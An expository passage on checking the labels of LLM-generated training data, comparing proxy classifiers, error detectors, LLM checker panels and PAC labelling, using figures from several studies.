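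A builder who has real texts and enough labelling time for a few hundred judgements should probably label the real texts and add generated ones as a supplement. This holds whether the generator's label errors are random or systematic, because the final training doesn't depend on those labels. Proxy classifiers have the advantage when real texts don't exist or can't be used, or when a task has so many classes that the sample contains only two or three examples of each.

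### Judging groups instead of single texts

Reading every instance of a repeated mistake wastes time. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) presents INSPECTOR, a tool that lets people judge many texts at once. The texts came from data augmentation, in which a program alters existing examples to make new ones, and each new text keeps the original's label. For example, deleting words from "ends up being surprisingly dull" can leave "up being surprisingly", which no longer fits the label "negative".

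INSPECTOR records which of 20 kinds of alteration produced each text. A user might check a few texts made by swapping a word for a synonym, see that most of their labels are still right, and approve all the synonym texts together. The tool can also group texts by linguistic features of the original, such as whether it contained a negation. For each text, it shows scores for grammar, fluency and likely label quality, along with GPT-3.5's predicted label.

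Fifteen computer science students tested INSPECTOR on 613 altered movie reviews and 763 altered tweets, some of them hateful. Each student spent up to 20 minutes on one dataset with INSPECTOR and up to 20 minutes on the other with a version that had none of its aids. They identified an average of 277 correctly labelled reviews with INSPECTOR and 82 without the aids, roughly three times as many. For tweets, the averages were 259 and 63, roughly four times as many.

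The students' accuracy hardly changed, going from 88% to 85.3% on the reviews and from 89.1% to 90.0% on the tweets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Similar accuracy on more texts still means more mistakes in total. If those rates applied to the reviews that the students approved, the number of mistakes would rise from about 10 of the 82 to about 41 of the 277.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from grouping, because the plain version also lacked the scores and the predictions. Eleven students approved texts in batches, about five groups each. Two preferred to review the texts one at a time, and one of them said she wanted to give an unbiased opinion of each. The students rated grouping by alteration the most useful aid, at 4.5 out of 7, and grouping by linguistic features the least useful, at 1.9. Several didn't see what the linguistic features had to do with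 label quality.

Kang and colleagues also trained BERT models on the texts that students had approved and attacked them with inputs altered to fool a classifier. On hate speech, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained on an equal number of randomly chosen texts. On movie reviews, the difference was only two percentage points, and four of the eight students' selections beat the random ones.

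A dataset written by an LLM has no list of alterations, but its builder knows the prompt, the temperature and any examples used for each text. For Aperstein and Apartsin's course reviews, the builder also knows the writing style. If one style confuses the LLM, a reviewer who groups the reviews by style will see it quickly. The students' ratings suggest that grouping texts by the cause of the errors helps, but grouping them by grammar that has no obvious connection to the label helps little.

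Reviewers can also group texts by their first few words. In some of Chung and colleagues' datasets, an average of 683 out-of-scope tweets began with "No matter what", and a reviewer could have rejected them all at once after reading a handful. A proxy classifier with an out-of-scope class would probably catch many of them too, but the reviewer would not learn that the group existed.

If the texts have no recorded information to group them by, a program can group them by similarity, as Cheng and colleagues did for their health-advice detector. They used k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of k cluster centres, with k set to 20. They then copied the label of each cluster's central text to the whole cluster. In their spot checks, 87.5% to 100% of the labels were correct.

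Labelling only the cluster centres greatly reduces the human work. The three collections contained 2,747, 3,400 and 9,925 generated texts, so with 20 clusters each, one human label covered an average of 137, 170 and 496 texts. But a wrong label at one centre would mislabel its whole cluster. In the proxy method, a wrong label is one of 180 training examples, and the others can outweigh it.

The spot checks may also misstate the accuracy of the labels. Cheng and colleagues took two texts from every cluster regardless of its size, so a text in a cluster of 50 was much more likely to be checked than one in a cluster of 300. If large clusters are more mixed than small ones, the true share of wrong labels is higher than the share found in the checks. Weighting each cluster's result by the number of texts in it would remove this bias.

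Proxy classifiers can also work better than clustering when a cluster mixes two classes, since the boundary between the classes can run through the cluster. Clustering is better at finding small, tight groups of errors. Suppose 17 texts out of 5,600 share an odd mistake. A random sample of 180 will miss all of them more often than not. A reviewer who labels the centres of 180 clusters, with an average of 31 texts each, has a fair chance of finding them, but with only 20 clusters they would almost certainly be hidden among other texts.

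### Finding the labels most likely to be wrong

Most texts in a random sample have correct labels, so people checking the sample spend most of their time confirming them. Annotation error detection tries to avoid this. A program scores every label by how likely it is to be wrong, and people read the texts whose labels are most likely to be wrong and correct any errors.

The simplest score is the task model's loss on each text after training on the dataset, errors included. The loss is large when the model gives the text's label a low probability. For example, a headline labelled "clickbait" is worth rechecking if the model gives "valid news" a very high probability. But a model trained for long enough memorises its training data, so it gives wrong labels high probabilities too, and the loss no longer identifies them.

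Confident learning, a widely used method, avoids the problem of memorisation by predicting each text's label with a model that wasn't trained on that text. In one common arrangement, the program divides the dataset into four parts, trains a model on three of them, and uses it to predict labels for the fourth. It repeats this for each part, which takes four extra rounds of training.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect wrong labels even after the model has memorised them. For each example, the method computes how one more training step on its label would change the model's parameters. Once the model has memorised the label, the change is tiny, but its pattern across the parameters still depends on both the content and the label. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither cats nor dogs.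 The method switches each example's label to the other class it most resembles, and flags the original label if the pattern fits better after the switch.

The AUC measures how well the scores separate wrong labels from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method averaged 0.95 across 22 tests on images. It averaged 0.72 on nine tests with text, each with around 40% of the labels wrong, but other scores taken from the finished model did worse on these, at 0.53 to 0.58.

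A builder who controls the training can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the examples early in training. On images, the ordinary loss after two passes through the data gave AUCs between 0.92 and 0.999, about as good as the new method on the finished model. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three language tasks where 39% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Their method flagged 40% to 47% of the examples after one pass, but mostly between 1% and 12% once the models had memorised the wrong labels.

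### Errors that a detector misses

Label errors between similar classes are harder to find than random ones, and they did the most damage in Khan and Misri's experiment. When Li and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20% of the pictures in one dataset, confident learning found the errors with an AUC of 0.998. When they instead mislabelled about the same share as a similar class, such as trucks as cars, the AUC fell to 0.919. On a dataset with 100 classes and 40% of the labels changed this way, it was 0.691, while their own method reached 0.935.

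Repeated errors in generated text could be even harder to detect. Suppose 400 sentences beginning "The purpose of this study was" are all mislabelled "background". Confident learning holds out 100 of them and trains on the other 300, which have the same wrong label. The model then confidently predicts "background" for the held-out sentences, which matches their labels, so the method flags none of them. Any detector that learns only from the dataset's own labels has this problem when no correctly labelled example contradicts the error.

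Error detection and the proxy method catch nearly opposite kinds of error. A detector can find a lone mislabelled sentence because it stands out from its correctly labelled neighbours, whereas a random sample of 180 would probably miss it. Proxies can fix repeated errors, which do more harm, so a builder who has to choose between the two methods should usually start with proxies.

The other limit on reading doubtful items is that only the texts people read get fixed. If 10% of 5,600 labels are wrong, 560 need correcting, and a reader with time for 180 can fix at most a third of them even with a perfect detector. The next table estimates how many wrong labels a reader would find among 180 texts. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong labels each follow a bell curve of the same width, and it uses the average AUCs from Li and colleagues' tests on text and images:

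| Share of labels wrong | Wrong labels in 5,600 | Found in a random sample | Found with an AUC of 0.72 | Found with an AUC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 18 | 67 | 169 |
| 2% | 112 | 4 | 16 | 68 |

At a 10% error rate, even the better detector leaves about 390 wrong labels in place. A proxy classifier trained on a random sample could in principle correct most of them, if they follow patterns. At a 2% error rate, the random sample contains only about four errors, which gives a proxy classifier very little to learn from, and every correct label it overturns adds a new error. With a good detector, a person reading the flagged items would be able to remove more than half of the errors with almost no risk of adding any. Reading the doubtful items is therefore the better choice when a generator makes few, scattered errors, as the best ones now do on some tasks.

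The detector with an AUC of 0.72 also gives a better mix for Zhu and colleagues' second training step, which began to lose its value once 70% of the human labels agreed with the original ones. In the 10% case, humans would correct the labels of 67 of the 180 texts, so agreement would be about 63%, compared with 90% in a random sample. However, this sample isn't typical of the dataset, so the builder can't use it to estimate the overall error rate.

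### Verifiers with outside knowledge

A verifier that doesn't learn from the dataset's labels can detect a mistake even when every example repeats it. *ACT as Human* proposes a pipeline in which one LLM labels existing texts or images and a second LLM estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then redo the labels with the highest estimates. The second LLM needs no training. It ranked errors better when it wrote out its reasoning first, and usually did best when it was a different model from the labeller.

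A small model trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 79.0% accuracy at classifying tweets by emotion. Replacing the most doubtful 18% of those labels with human ones raised accuracy to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% reached using only human labels. For irony, replacing 34% of the labels raised accuracy from 60.7% to 68.2%, compared with 70.2% using only human labels. Four further tasks used images. On most of the six tasks, the result came within 2 points of full human labelling.

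These budgets are much larger than a few hundred labels. 18% of 5,600 texts is about 1,000, and 34% is about 1,900. The researchers also set each budget equal to the labeller's true error rate, which a builder wouldn't know in advance. With that budget, a perfect verifier could catch every error, so the gap that remains on each task is roughly the loss from using an imperfect one. The method is also untested on generated text, where the label to verify would be the class named in the prompt.

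A builder can instead train the verifier on human judgements. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that extracts facts from documents into tables. Before the main run, a person or a committee of stronger LLMs marks each value in a small extracted sample right or wrong. Small classifiers then learn to predict errors from the extracting LLM's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while it writes an answer. The builder chooses which layers to use and trains one classifier for each.

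The system can flag a value if most of the classifiers predict an error, or if enough of them disagree with the majority. A more elaborate version groups similar combinations of classifier outputs and has a statistical guarantee about the share of errors it flags. People or a stronger LLM then correct the flagged values. Chao and colleagues report that errors fell from as much as 30% of table rows to below 1%. People also have to check the false alarms, so the amount of reading depends on how many there are.

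This design uses the initial sample much as the proxy method does, but Chao and colleagues' classifiers learn to predict whether the LLM made a mistake, so they need examples of mistakes. A random sample of 180 texts would contain 54 mistakes at a 30% error rate but only about four at 2%. A proxy classifier learns which class a text belongs to, so every reviewed text helps to train it, including those whose labels were already right. Hidden states are also available only for LLMs the builder can run directly, which excludes many commercial models. A trained verifier therefore suits a builder who runs an open model that makes frequent errors and who can keep paying people to read the texts the verifier flags. If people can read only a few hundred texts in total, the same sample would probably be more useful for training proxy classifiers, which can correct the labels of texts that nobody reads.

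## An LLM checks every item

An LLM can also correct the labels of texts that nobody reads, and it can start without any training examples. The builder gives it a generated text, the text's label and a definition of each class, and it confirms or changes the label. If the LLM is accurate enough, the builder doesn't need a proxy classifier and can instead use the human labels to help choose an LLM checker and estimate how often it is wrong.

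In Chung and colleagues' experiment, relabelling every text greatly improved the task models, but for most tasks the simulated reviewer was trained on thousands of real texts. A general-purpose LLM might now be able to do the same work from written definitions.

Having an LLM check every item no longer costs much. Aperstein and Apartsin spent about $1.70 to have GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, audit all 10,000 of their course reviews. Scarinci and colleagues report costs of $0.14 to $4.39 per 1,000 product descriptions, depending on the model. At those rates, checking 5,600 texts once costs roughly $1 to $25, about what a builder would pay people to label 180 short texts.

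### Asking the same model or a different one

The simplest design is self-checking, in which the model that produced a label reviews it; in cross-checking, a different model does. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 1,881 messages from online maths tutoring. An LLM sorted the tutors' messages into 11 kinds of teaching move, such as giving a hint or asking students to explain their reasoning. Then the same LLM or another one reread each message alongside the written definitions and kept or changed the label.

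Average agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32 without a check, 0.64 with self-checking and 0.44 with cross-checking. The results of cross-checking depended on the pair of models. Google's Gemini often improved the labels from Anthropic's Claude, but OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made Gemini's worse.

Having the same model check its own labels helped more than having a different model check them, which is surprising and needs confirmation. Gemini had helped to create the reference labels. It and a researcher each labelled every message, and where they disagreed, a second person chose between the two answers without knowing which was Gemini's. Under this procedure, about 88% of the reference labels were the ones Gemini had given. Yet in the experiment, Gemini's unchecked labels agreed poorly with the reference, as the other models' did. Self-checking may therefore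 have helped so much because the first attempt was unusually weak. The reported averages are also inconsistent. With Gemini at 0.77 and GPT-5 at 0.73 after self-checking, an overall mean of 0.64 would put Claude at 0.42, but Ahtisham and colleagues report that all three passed 0.60.

### Checking during generation

A builder can also run the check before a text enters the dataset. Monfared and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, write review sentences that expressed a given sentiment about given features of a restaurant or laptop. The pipeline checked that each sentence contained the required words, and then the same model judged whether the sentiment was right. If a sentence failed either check, the model wrote a new one.

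A separate fine-tuned model then evaluated 1,800 restaurant sentences from this pipeline and 1,800 from plain prompting. It found the intended features in 78% of the pipeline sentences and 44% of the others, and the intended sentiment in 80% and 73%. Much of the improvement was therefore in whether particular words appeared, which an ordinary text search can check. Qwen2.5-14B had approved the sentiment of all 1,800 pipeline sentences, but the separate model classified a fifth of them differently, and some of those differences will be its own errors. The pipeline also copied the style of real reviews, so checking may not account for all of the improvement.

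In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) compared generated labels with human judgement before and after each check. They instructed AI customer-service agents to behave well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, and produced pairs of conversations in which one was meant to be better. Two small LLMs then compared each pair in turn, and the pipeline discarded the pair if either LLM preferred the conversation meant to be worse. The 1,000 pairs that remained cost $0.024 each, including generation.

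Six people judged a sample of 150 pairs, with three people judging each pair. The majority judgment matched 73.3% of the labels before any check, 84.2% after one LLM had checked them and 84.6% after both had. The first LLM rejected 36 pairs, of which 22 had wrong labels. The second rejected ten more, but eight of those had correct labels. The second LLM had also written the instructions for the agents, which may be one reason it caught so few errors.

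### A panel of 21 judges

Builders can also have several LLMs vote on each label. Scarinci and colleagues did this for SynthAVE, their dataset of 12,726 product texts in Spanish, French, Italian and German. Each item pairs a text with a claim about the product, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The label records whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. LLMs from seven developers, each used with three differently worded prompts, formed a panel of 21 judges, and the majority answer became the panel's label.

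The panel agreed with the generation-time label on 11,310 items, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted those labels. An expert settled the other 1,416 and found the original label wrong in 946, which puts the accuracy of the original labels at 92.6%. The panel was right in 786 of those 946. By subtraction, the panel and the original label were both wrong in 160 items, and the panel had disagreed with a correct label in the remaining 470.

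Without the expert, the panel would have added about six errors for every ten it fixed, and label accuracy would have risen only to 95.0%. Scarinci and colleagues also report that the panel was right 98.0% of the time when it flagged a label as wrong, but the counts give 67% (946 out of 1,416).

A single judge would have done worse. The average judge was 88.0% accurate and the best 92.1%, so even the best was slightly less accurate than the labels it was checking. The comparison slightly understates the judges' accuracy, because it treats every label that the panel accepted as correct. But it shows that a capable LLM can damage a dataset whose labels are already good.

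Adding models from different developers helped more than adding prompts. Three judges from three developers averaged 91.8%, while three prompts for one model averaged 89.9%. A panel of nine judges, using three prompts for each of three developers' models, averaged 93.7%. Scarinci and colleagues price a nine-judge panel at $2.08 per 1,000 items, compared with $22.83 for all 21 judges.

The size of the majority is a useful guide to which labels people should read:

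| Share of judges in the majority | Items | Accuracy of the panel's label |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70–85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85% | 9,958 | 98.8% |

Items with less than 70% agreement made up 11% of the dataset but contained about half the panel's errors. A builder could have people check those items, or use PAC labelling, which chooses the cut-off so that the final error rate is very likely to stay below a set limit.

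The accuracies in the table are partly circular, because nobody checked most of the labels on which the panel and the generator agreed. Scarinci and colleagues report 100% accuracy for the 4,612 unanimous items, but all of these matched the original label and so were automatically counted as correct. For better evidence, an expert audited 400 accepted items and overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels and 12 of the 300 others. The true error rate for unanimous items could still be as high as 3%, because the audit covered only 100 of them.

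After the expert settled the disputes, Scarinci and colleagues estimated the final label accuracy at 97.9%. The process took 1,416 expert decisions and a 400-item audit, about ten times as much reading as a sample of 180 items. LLMs greatly reduced the human work, but much of the gain in accuracy came from the expert.

### Using people to choose and test the checker

The team behind Apertus, an open LLM that Swiss universities released in 2025, used human labels to choose a classifier for finding politically or socially sensitive prompts in a large collection of training data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers labelled a representative subset and the team tested several classifiers against those labels. The team selected one based on Qwen3-32B, another open Alibaba model, and ran it on the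 whole collection. According to *Apertus* (2025), the annotators came from ETH Zürich and EPFL, which led the project, and rated sensitivity from 0 to 3. The prompts had no generation-time labels to correct, but a builder could choose a checker for generated texts in the same way.

Such a test is worthwhile because a model's price and release date are poor guides to how well it will do. Chang and colleagues asked 25 LLMs to score the conversations in their pairs. Claude Opus 5 gave the better conversation a higher score in 85.1% of pairs, while the small Qwen3-4B did so in only 36.8%, largely because it often gave both the same score. But GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, was right on 79.4% of pairs, about the same as the newer and larger GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.7%. Results also varied by criterion, with GPT-5.6 Sol right on 97% of pairs for friendliness but 64% for clarity.

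A sample of 180 is enough to rule out a bad checker but not to show which of two good ones is better. If a checker gets 90% of the sample right, its true accuracy could be about four points higher or lower. When the builder picks the best of many checkers, its score on the sample will be partly due to luck, so the builder needs labels on new items to measure its accuracy fairly.

Aperstein and Apartsin used people to test both their labels and their automatic audit. In one test, they planted errors in real student feedback that people had already labelled, either by reversing a sentiment or by adding a topic that the review didn't mention. Their GPT auditor rejected 89% of the reversed sentiments and 87% of the added topics, but it accepted only 69% of the correct labels. If it performed equally well on 5,600 generated texts with one label each, 10% of them wrong, it would flag about 490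 wrong labels and 1,560 correct ones. About three-quarters of the flagged texts would be false alarms, but rereading them would still take much less time than rereading all 5,600.

The other test used 300 generated reviews. Three annotators looked for each declared topic without knowing whether the generator had been asked to include it. By majority vote, they found 70% of the topics. Their answers matched the audit's in 76% of cases, not much better than the 70% an auditor would get by always answering "present".

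The audit's scores were somewhat informative. People confirmed 55% of the topics in the lowest-scoring quarter of the sample and 79% in the highest-scoring quarter. The scores reflected sentiment as well as whether a topic was present, so they were unlikely to match people's judgements perfectly. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other about sentiment, which limits how well any checker could do.

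Training results give stronger support. BERT models trained on the 2,500 reviews with the lowest audit scores predicted sentiment in real student feedback with a mean squared error of 0.71, compared with 0.39 for models trained on 2,500 of the highest-scoring reviews. An audit can therefore separate good training texts from bad ones on average, even when many of its individual judgements are wrong.

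### Errors that generator and checker share

A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the generator. If both get a class wrong in the same way, the generator will write the wrong kind of text for that class and the checker will approve it. Adding more checkers that make the same mistake doesn't help much.

Researchers measure the overlap by estimating how many independent judges a panel is worth:

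$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ̄ is 0 and the judges count as n independent votes, but if all the judges fail on the same items, ρ̄ is 1 and they count as one. Scarinci and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36, so their 21 judges counted as about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different models, so changing the model reduced the overlap but left most of it.

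Kohli reports a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine LLM judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges chose "contradiction". The panel's unanimous vote hides such systematic errors, which are the most worrying kind for a training set.

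*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous vote by ten open models is worth about as much as the votes of 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not fully explain the shared errors, so a builder can't assume that models from different companies will catch each other's mistakes. A checker may also share errors with the LLM that generated the data, so its agreement with the generation-time label may be weaker evidence than it seems.

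A panel of LLM checkers can still be useful when its members aren't independent. SynthAVE's full panel was about three points more accurate than its best member, and it found hundreds of the generator's wrong labels. Aperstein and Apartsin also found little sign that an auditor from the generator's own model family was at a disadvantage. A GPT model had written their course reviews, but this test used feedback that people had written, with errors that the researchers had planted. The GPT auditor's agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.56, and Gemini's had a kappa of 0.62. This shows that GPT could recognise a wrong label, but it doesn't show that GPT could recognise the mistakes a GPT generator tends to make.

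### When people redo the doubtful labels

A builder could try to avoid shared errors by having people redo the labels an LLM is unsure about. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested two ways to find those labels. They had small Qwen2.5 models label real texts for four tasks, then trained RoBERTa classifiers on those labels. Classifiers trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels, by 0.9 points on film reviews, 3.5 on product categories, 7.2 on offensive tweets and 12.1 on political manifestos.

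One method ranked the labels by the LLM's confidence and replaced the least confident with human labels. The other prompted the LLM several times with different examples and used a human label if its answer changed. Lu and Smith summarise the methods as closing 60% to 75% of the gap to human labels, but their accuracy figures are more mixed. Repeated prompting closed 57% to 84% of the gap, depending on the task, while replacing low-confidence labels did not improve accuracy on three of the four tasks. Because people supplied the replacement labels, an LLM alone would presumably have closed less of the gap.

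These results may not apply to current checkers because the labelling models were small and dated from 2024. On product categories, accuracy was 66% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model and 93% with labels from the 7-billion-parameter one. Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as LLMs improve. But an LLM can confidently and consistently give an answer that the builder would reject, and neither method would find such errors even with a better model.

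The strongest evidence that human labels still add something comes from an early test in Liu and colleagues' reward-model project, where human filtering helped far more than LLM filtering alone.

### Proxy classifier or LLM checker

The few direct comparisons between small trained models and LLMs don't quite match this choice. Aperstein and Apartsin trained BERT on 8,000 of their generated reviews and tested how well it found the declared topics in 1,000 others. It scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed topics and false ones. GPT-5.2, given only instructions, scored 0.252, and four other LLMs from four companies scored between 0.239 and 0.267. Marking every topic as present would have scored 0.183.

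BERT may have beaten the LLMs largely by learning the generator's habits rather than by understanding the reviews. It was trained on thousands of labels from the same generator, while the LLMs were not, and the test counted the generation-time labels as correct even though many were wrong. Pecher and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on human-labelled data. Their small models still beat an LLM on average, but that LLM was Llama-3 70B, which is now old. Neither study compared a current LLM with a proxy classifier trained on 180 human labels.

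The difference in cost matters only for very large datasets. Proxy classifiers cost almost nothing to run once the builder has computed the embeddings. For 5,600 texts, they save at most about $25 compared with a single LLM judge. For a million texts, at Scarinci and colleagues' prices, one LLM judge would cost between $140 and $4,390, and their full panel would cost about $22,800.

Proxies also make it easy to keep texts private, since BERT and a linear classifier run on an ordinary computer. With a commercial LLM checker, the builder has to send every text to another company. This reveals nothing new if the same company's model wrote the texts from a public description, but it matters when the texts imitate private records, such as messages from patients. In that case the builder can run an open model locally, as the Apertus team did with theirs on a Swiss supercomputer, but a good one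 needs far more hardware than a proxy.

An LLM adapts to the builder's own definition of a class better than a proxy does if the builder can write that definition down. The builder can add a rule such as "Count a teasing headline as clickbait only if it withholds the main fact" to the prompt, and the LLM can apply it straight away, even to a class with no examples in the sample. A proxy would need enough labelled headlines to learn the rule. But builders often recognise a class without being able to define it. A proxy can then adapt better, because the builder's labels contain information that the prompt lacks. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt doesn't always solve this. In Aperstein and Apartsin's test, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with three or five examples than with none. In Ahtisham and colleagues' study, agreement with the reference was still low for some tutoring moves after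 checking, despite written definitions and examples.

An LLM checker's decisions are easier to understand than a linear classifier's because it can give a reason for each change, as SynthAVE's judges did. A reviewer may notice from a few of these reasons that the prompt is ambiguous. However, a reason can sound convincing when the label is wrong, and the checker's decisions may change if a company updates the model between datasets. A linear classifier gives no reasons, and its weights apply to embedding values that a reader can't interpret. But it always gives the same answer for the same text, and the builder can look up the most similar texts in the human-labelled sample to see where a decision probably came from.

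A builder can test both methods on the same 180 labels before choosing one. The LLM checker labels all 180 texts. For the proxies, the builder holds out a fifth of the sample at a time, much as confident learning does. A difference of ten points would probably be enough to choose between the methods, but two points would be too small. Using both also takes little extra work. Lu and Smith suggest training a simple model on embeddings to predict where an LLM's labels are likely to be wrong, and the existing proxies can do something similar. A text on which a proxy and the LLM checker disagree is a good candidate for a person to read, because the proxy learned the classes from the builder's labels and the LLM did not.

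## What a random check can guarantee

Proxy classifiers and LLM checkers leave an unknown number of wrong labels, even when they are confident or unanimous. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) call it untenable to replace human labels directly with AI labels, particularly where label quality is critical. On this view, a builder should first measure how many labels could be wrong by having a person read a random sample of the finished dataset.

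### The audit sample

An audit sample is a fresh random sample of texts that a person labels only to measure the error of the finished dataset. It has to be random because other selections, such as the texts an error detector flags, distort the measurement.

The audit sample also has to be separate from the initial sample. The proxies learned from those 180 texts, and the builder has already corrected their labels, so the sample would look almost perfect even if the other 5,420 texts were full of mistakes. Texts that the builder used to set the weight w or choose an LLM checker cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If the builder fixes a pattern of errors that an audit exposed, they need a new sample to measure the improved dataset.

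Suppose a person reads 300 randomly chosen texts and finds no wrong labels. If 1% of the labels in the dataset were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate. The builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong. A dataset of 5,600 texts could still contain about 56 wrong labels. When a check of n texts finds no wrong labels, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

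When an audit does find errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which finding so few would have only a 5% chance:

| Texts audited | No errors found | 2 errors found | 5 errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
| 180 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The upper bound on the error rate is well above the share of errors found in the sample, so a dataset can fail its audit even when its true error rate is within the limit. A builder who audits 300 texts to show that at most 5% of the labels are wrong can find no more than eight errors. A dataset with 2% of its labels wrong would pass about 85% of the time, and one with 4% wrong would pass only about 15% of the time.

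Reading 300 texts takes almost two and a half hours at the pace of Yotkova and colleagues' annotators, which is longer than labelling the initial sample took. The audit also corrects only the few errors it finds. If the bound is too high, the builder still has to decide which unread texts a person should check.

### PAC labelling

Probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling combines the measurement with that decision. The builder chooses a limit ε on the share of wrong labels and a permitted chance of failure α. The method then produces a dataset of n labels for which

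$$\frac{\text{number of wrong labels}}{n} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\alpha$$

The labels are "approximately correct" because some may be wrong, and "probably" so because the method can fail. Candès and colleagues set α to 5% throughout. The procedure has five steps:

1. A model labels every text and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the texts.
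3. For each possible threshold, a program considers keeping the machine's labels up to that level of uncertainty and giving all the other texts to experts. It uses the sample to compute an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that would then be wrong.
4. The program finds the lowest threshold at which this bound exceeds ε.
5. Experts label every text at or above that threshold, and the machine's labels stand for the rest.

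Suppose the limit is 5%, and the bound is 2% at an uncertainty score of 0.1, 4.2% at 0.2 and 5.8% at 0.3, with no scores in between. Items that score 0.2 or lower then keep their machine labels, and experts label the rest.

The random sample may include doubtful texts more often than others, as long as the program corrects for this when it counts errors. For example, an error in a text that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten errors.

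In the proof, raising the threshold keeps more machine labels, so the share of wrong labels can only grow. There is therefore one true cut-off where the share first exceeds 5%, and the method fails only if it chooses a threshold at or above that cut-off. To do so, the program must have computed a bound of 5% or less at the cut-off, where the true share is above 5%. A bound that is valid 95% of the time makes this mistake at most 5% of the time. The program needs no extra margin for examining thousands of thresholds, because it can fail only if the bound is wrong at the cut-off.

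The limit is proven to hold even if the machine is inaccurate or its uncertainty scores are poor, but experts then have to label more texts.

### What the guarantee costs

Candès and colleagues tested the method on existing texts that people had already labelled. GPT-4o supplied the machine labels and stated its own confidence in each. They ran every test 1,000 times with a limit of 5%:

| Task | GPT-4o's labels wrong | Expert labels saved | Error rate that 95% of runs stayed below |
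|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The method met its guarantee, but experts still had to label between 72% and 86% of the texts. Asking an expert only when GPT-4o's reported uncertainty was 10% or more would have required fewer expert labels on all three tasks. However, this simple rule would have left 10.1% of the stance labels and 7.1% of the misinformation labels wrong, and the builder could not have known which tasks it suited.

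Some of the cost arises because the bound is cautious. A simpler bound, based on the textbook normal approximation, saved two to four percentage points more, but the error rate that 95% of runs stayed below rose to between 5.2% and 5.9%, slightly over the limit.

The number of labels saved depends more on the uncertainty scores than on the model's accuracy. GPT-4o was most accurate on misinformation, yet the method saved more labels on global warming. Adjusting the scores for each group of news sources raised the saving on political bias from 13.7% to 16.7%. Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, and training a router to choose between the two models for each article produced a larger gain. GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the expert labels and Claude about 8%, but together they saved 42%. The router is trained on a small set of articles that experts have labelled in full.

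Proxy review takes far less expert time. In a dataset of 5,600 texts, reducing expert review by 14% to 28% would still leave about 4,000 to 4,800 texts, or 32 to 39 hours of reading at the pace of Yotkova and colleagues' annotators. Chung and colleagues' largest sample was 270 texts, about 5% of that number, which would take just over two hours at the same pace. But their proxies provide no upper limit on the errors that remain.

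PAC labelling can need fewer expert labels for generated text than the comparison suggests, because GPT-4o's labels were wrong far more often than those of many current generators. If a dataset's error rate is already well below the limit, the random sample alone can show this. Experts then have nothing more to label, so PAC labelling takes no more of their work than an audit would.

If the dataset is over the limit, the cost depends on how well the uncertainty scores separate wrong labels from right ones. Suppose 560 of 5,600 labels are wrong, and the builder wants at most 280. The next table estimates how many texts experts would have to label, using the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier estimates for error detectors. The last column is higher because a bound from 300 random labels stays below 5% only if the sample shows no more than eight errors:

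| Uncertainty score | Texts to label if the errors were known | Texts to label with a threshold set from 300 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 2,800 | 4,100 |
| AUC of 0.72 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| AUC of 0.95 | 330 | 630 |

These figures exclude the 300 random labels. With a good score, a builder could halve a 10% error rate, and know they had done so, by reading less than a fifth of the dataset. The machine labels can come from any source. A builder could use the proxies' corrected labels, with the proxies' confidence as the score, as long as the random sample is separate from the one that trained the proxies.

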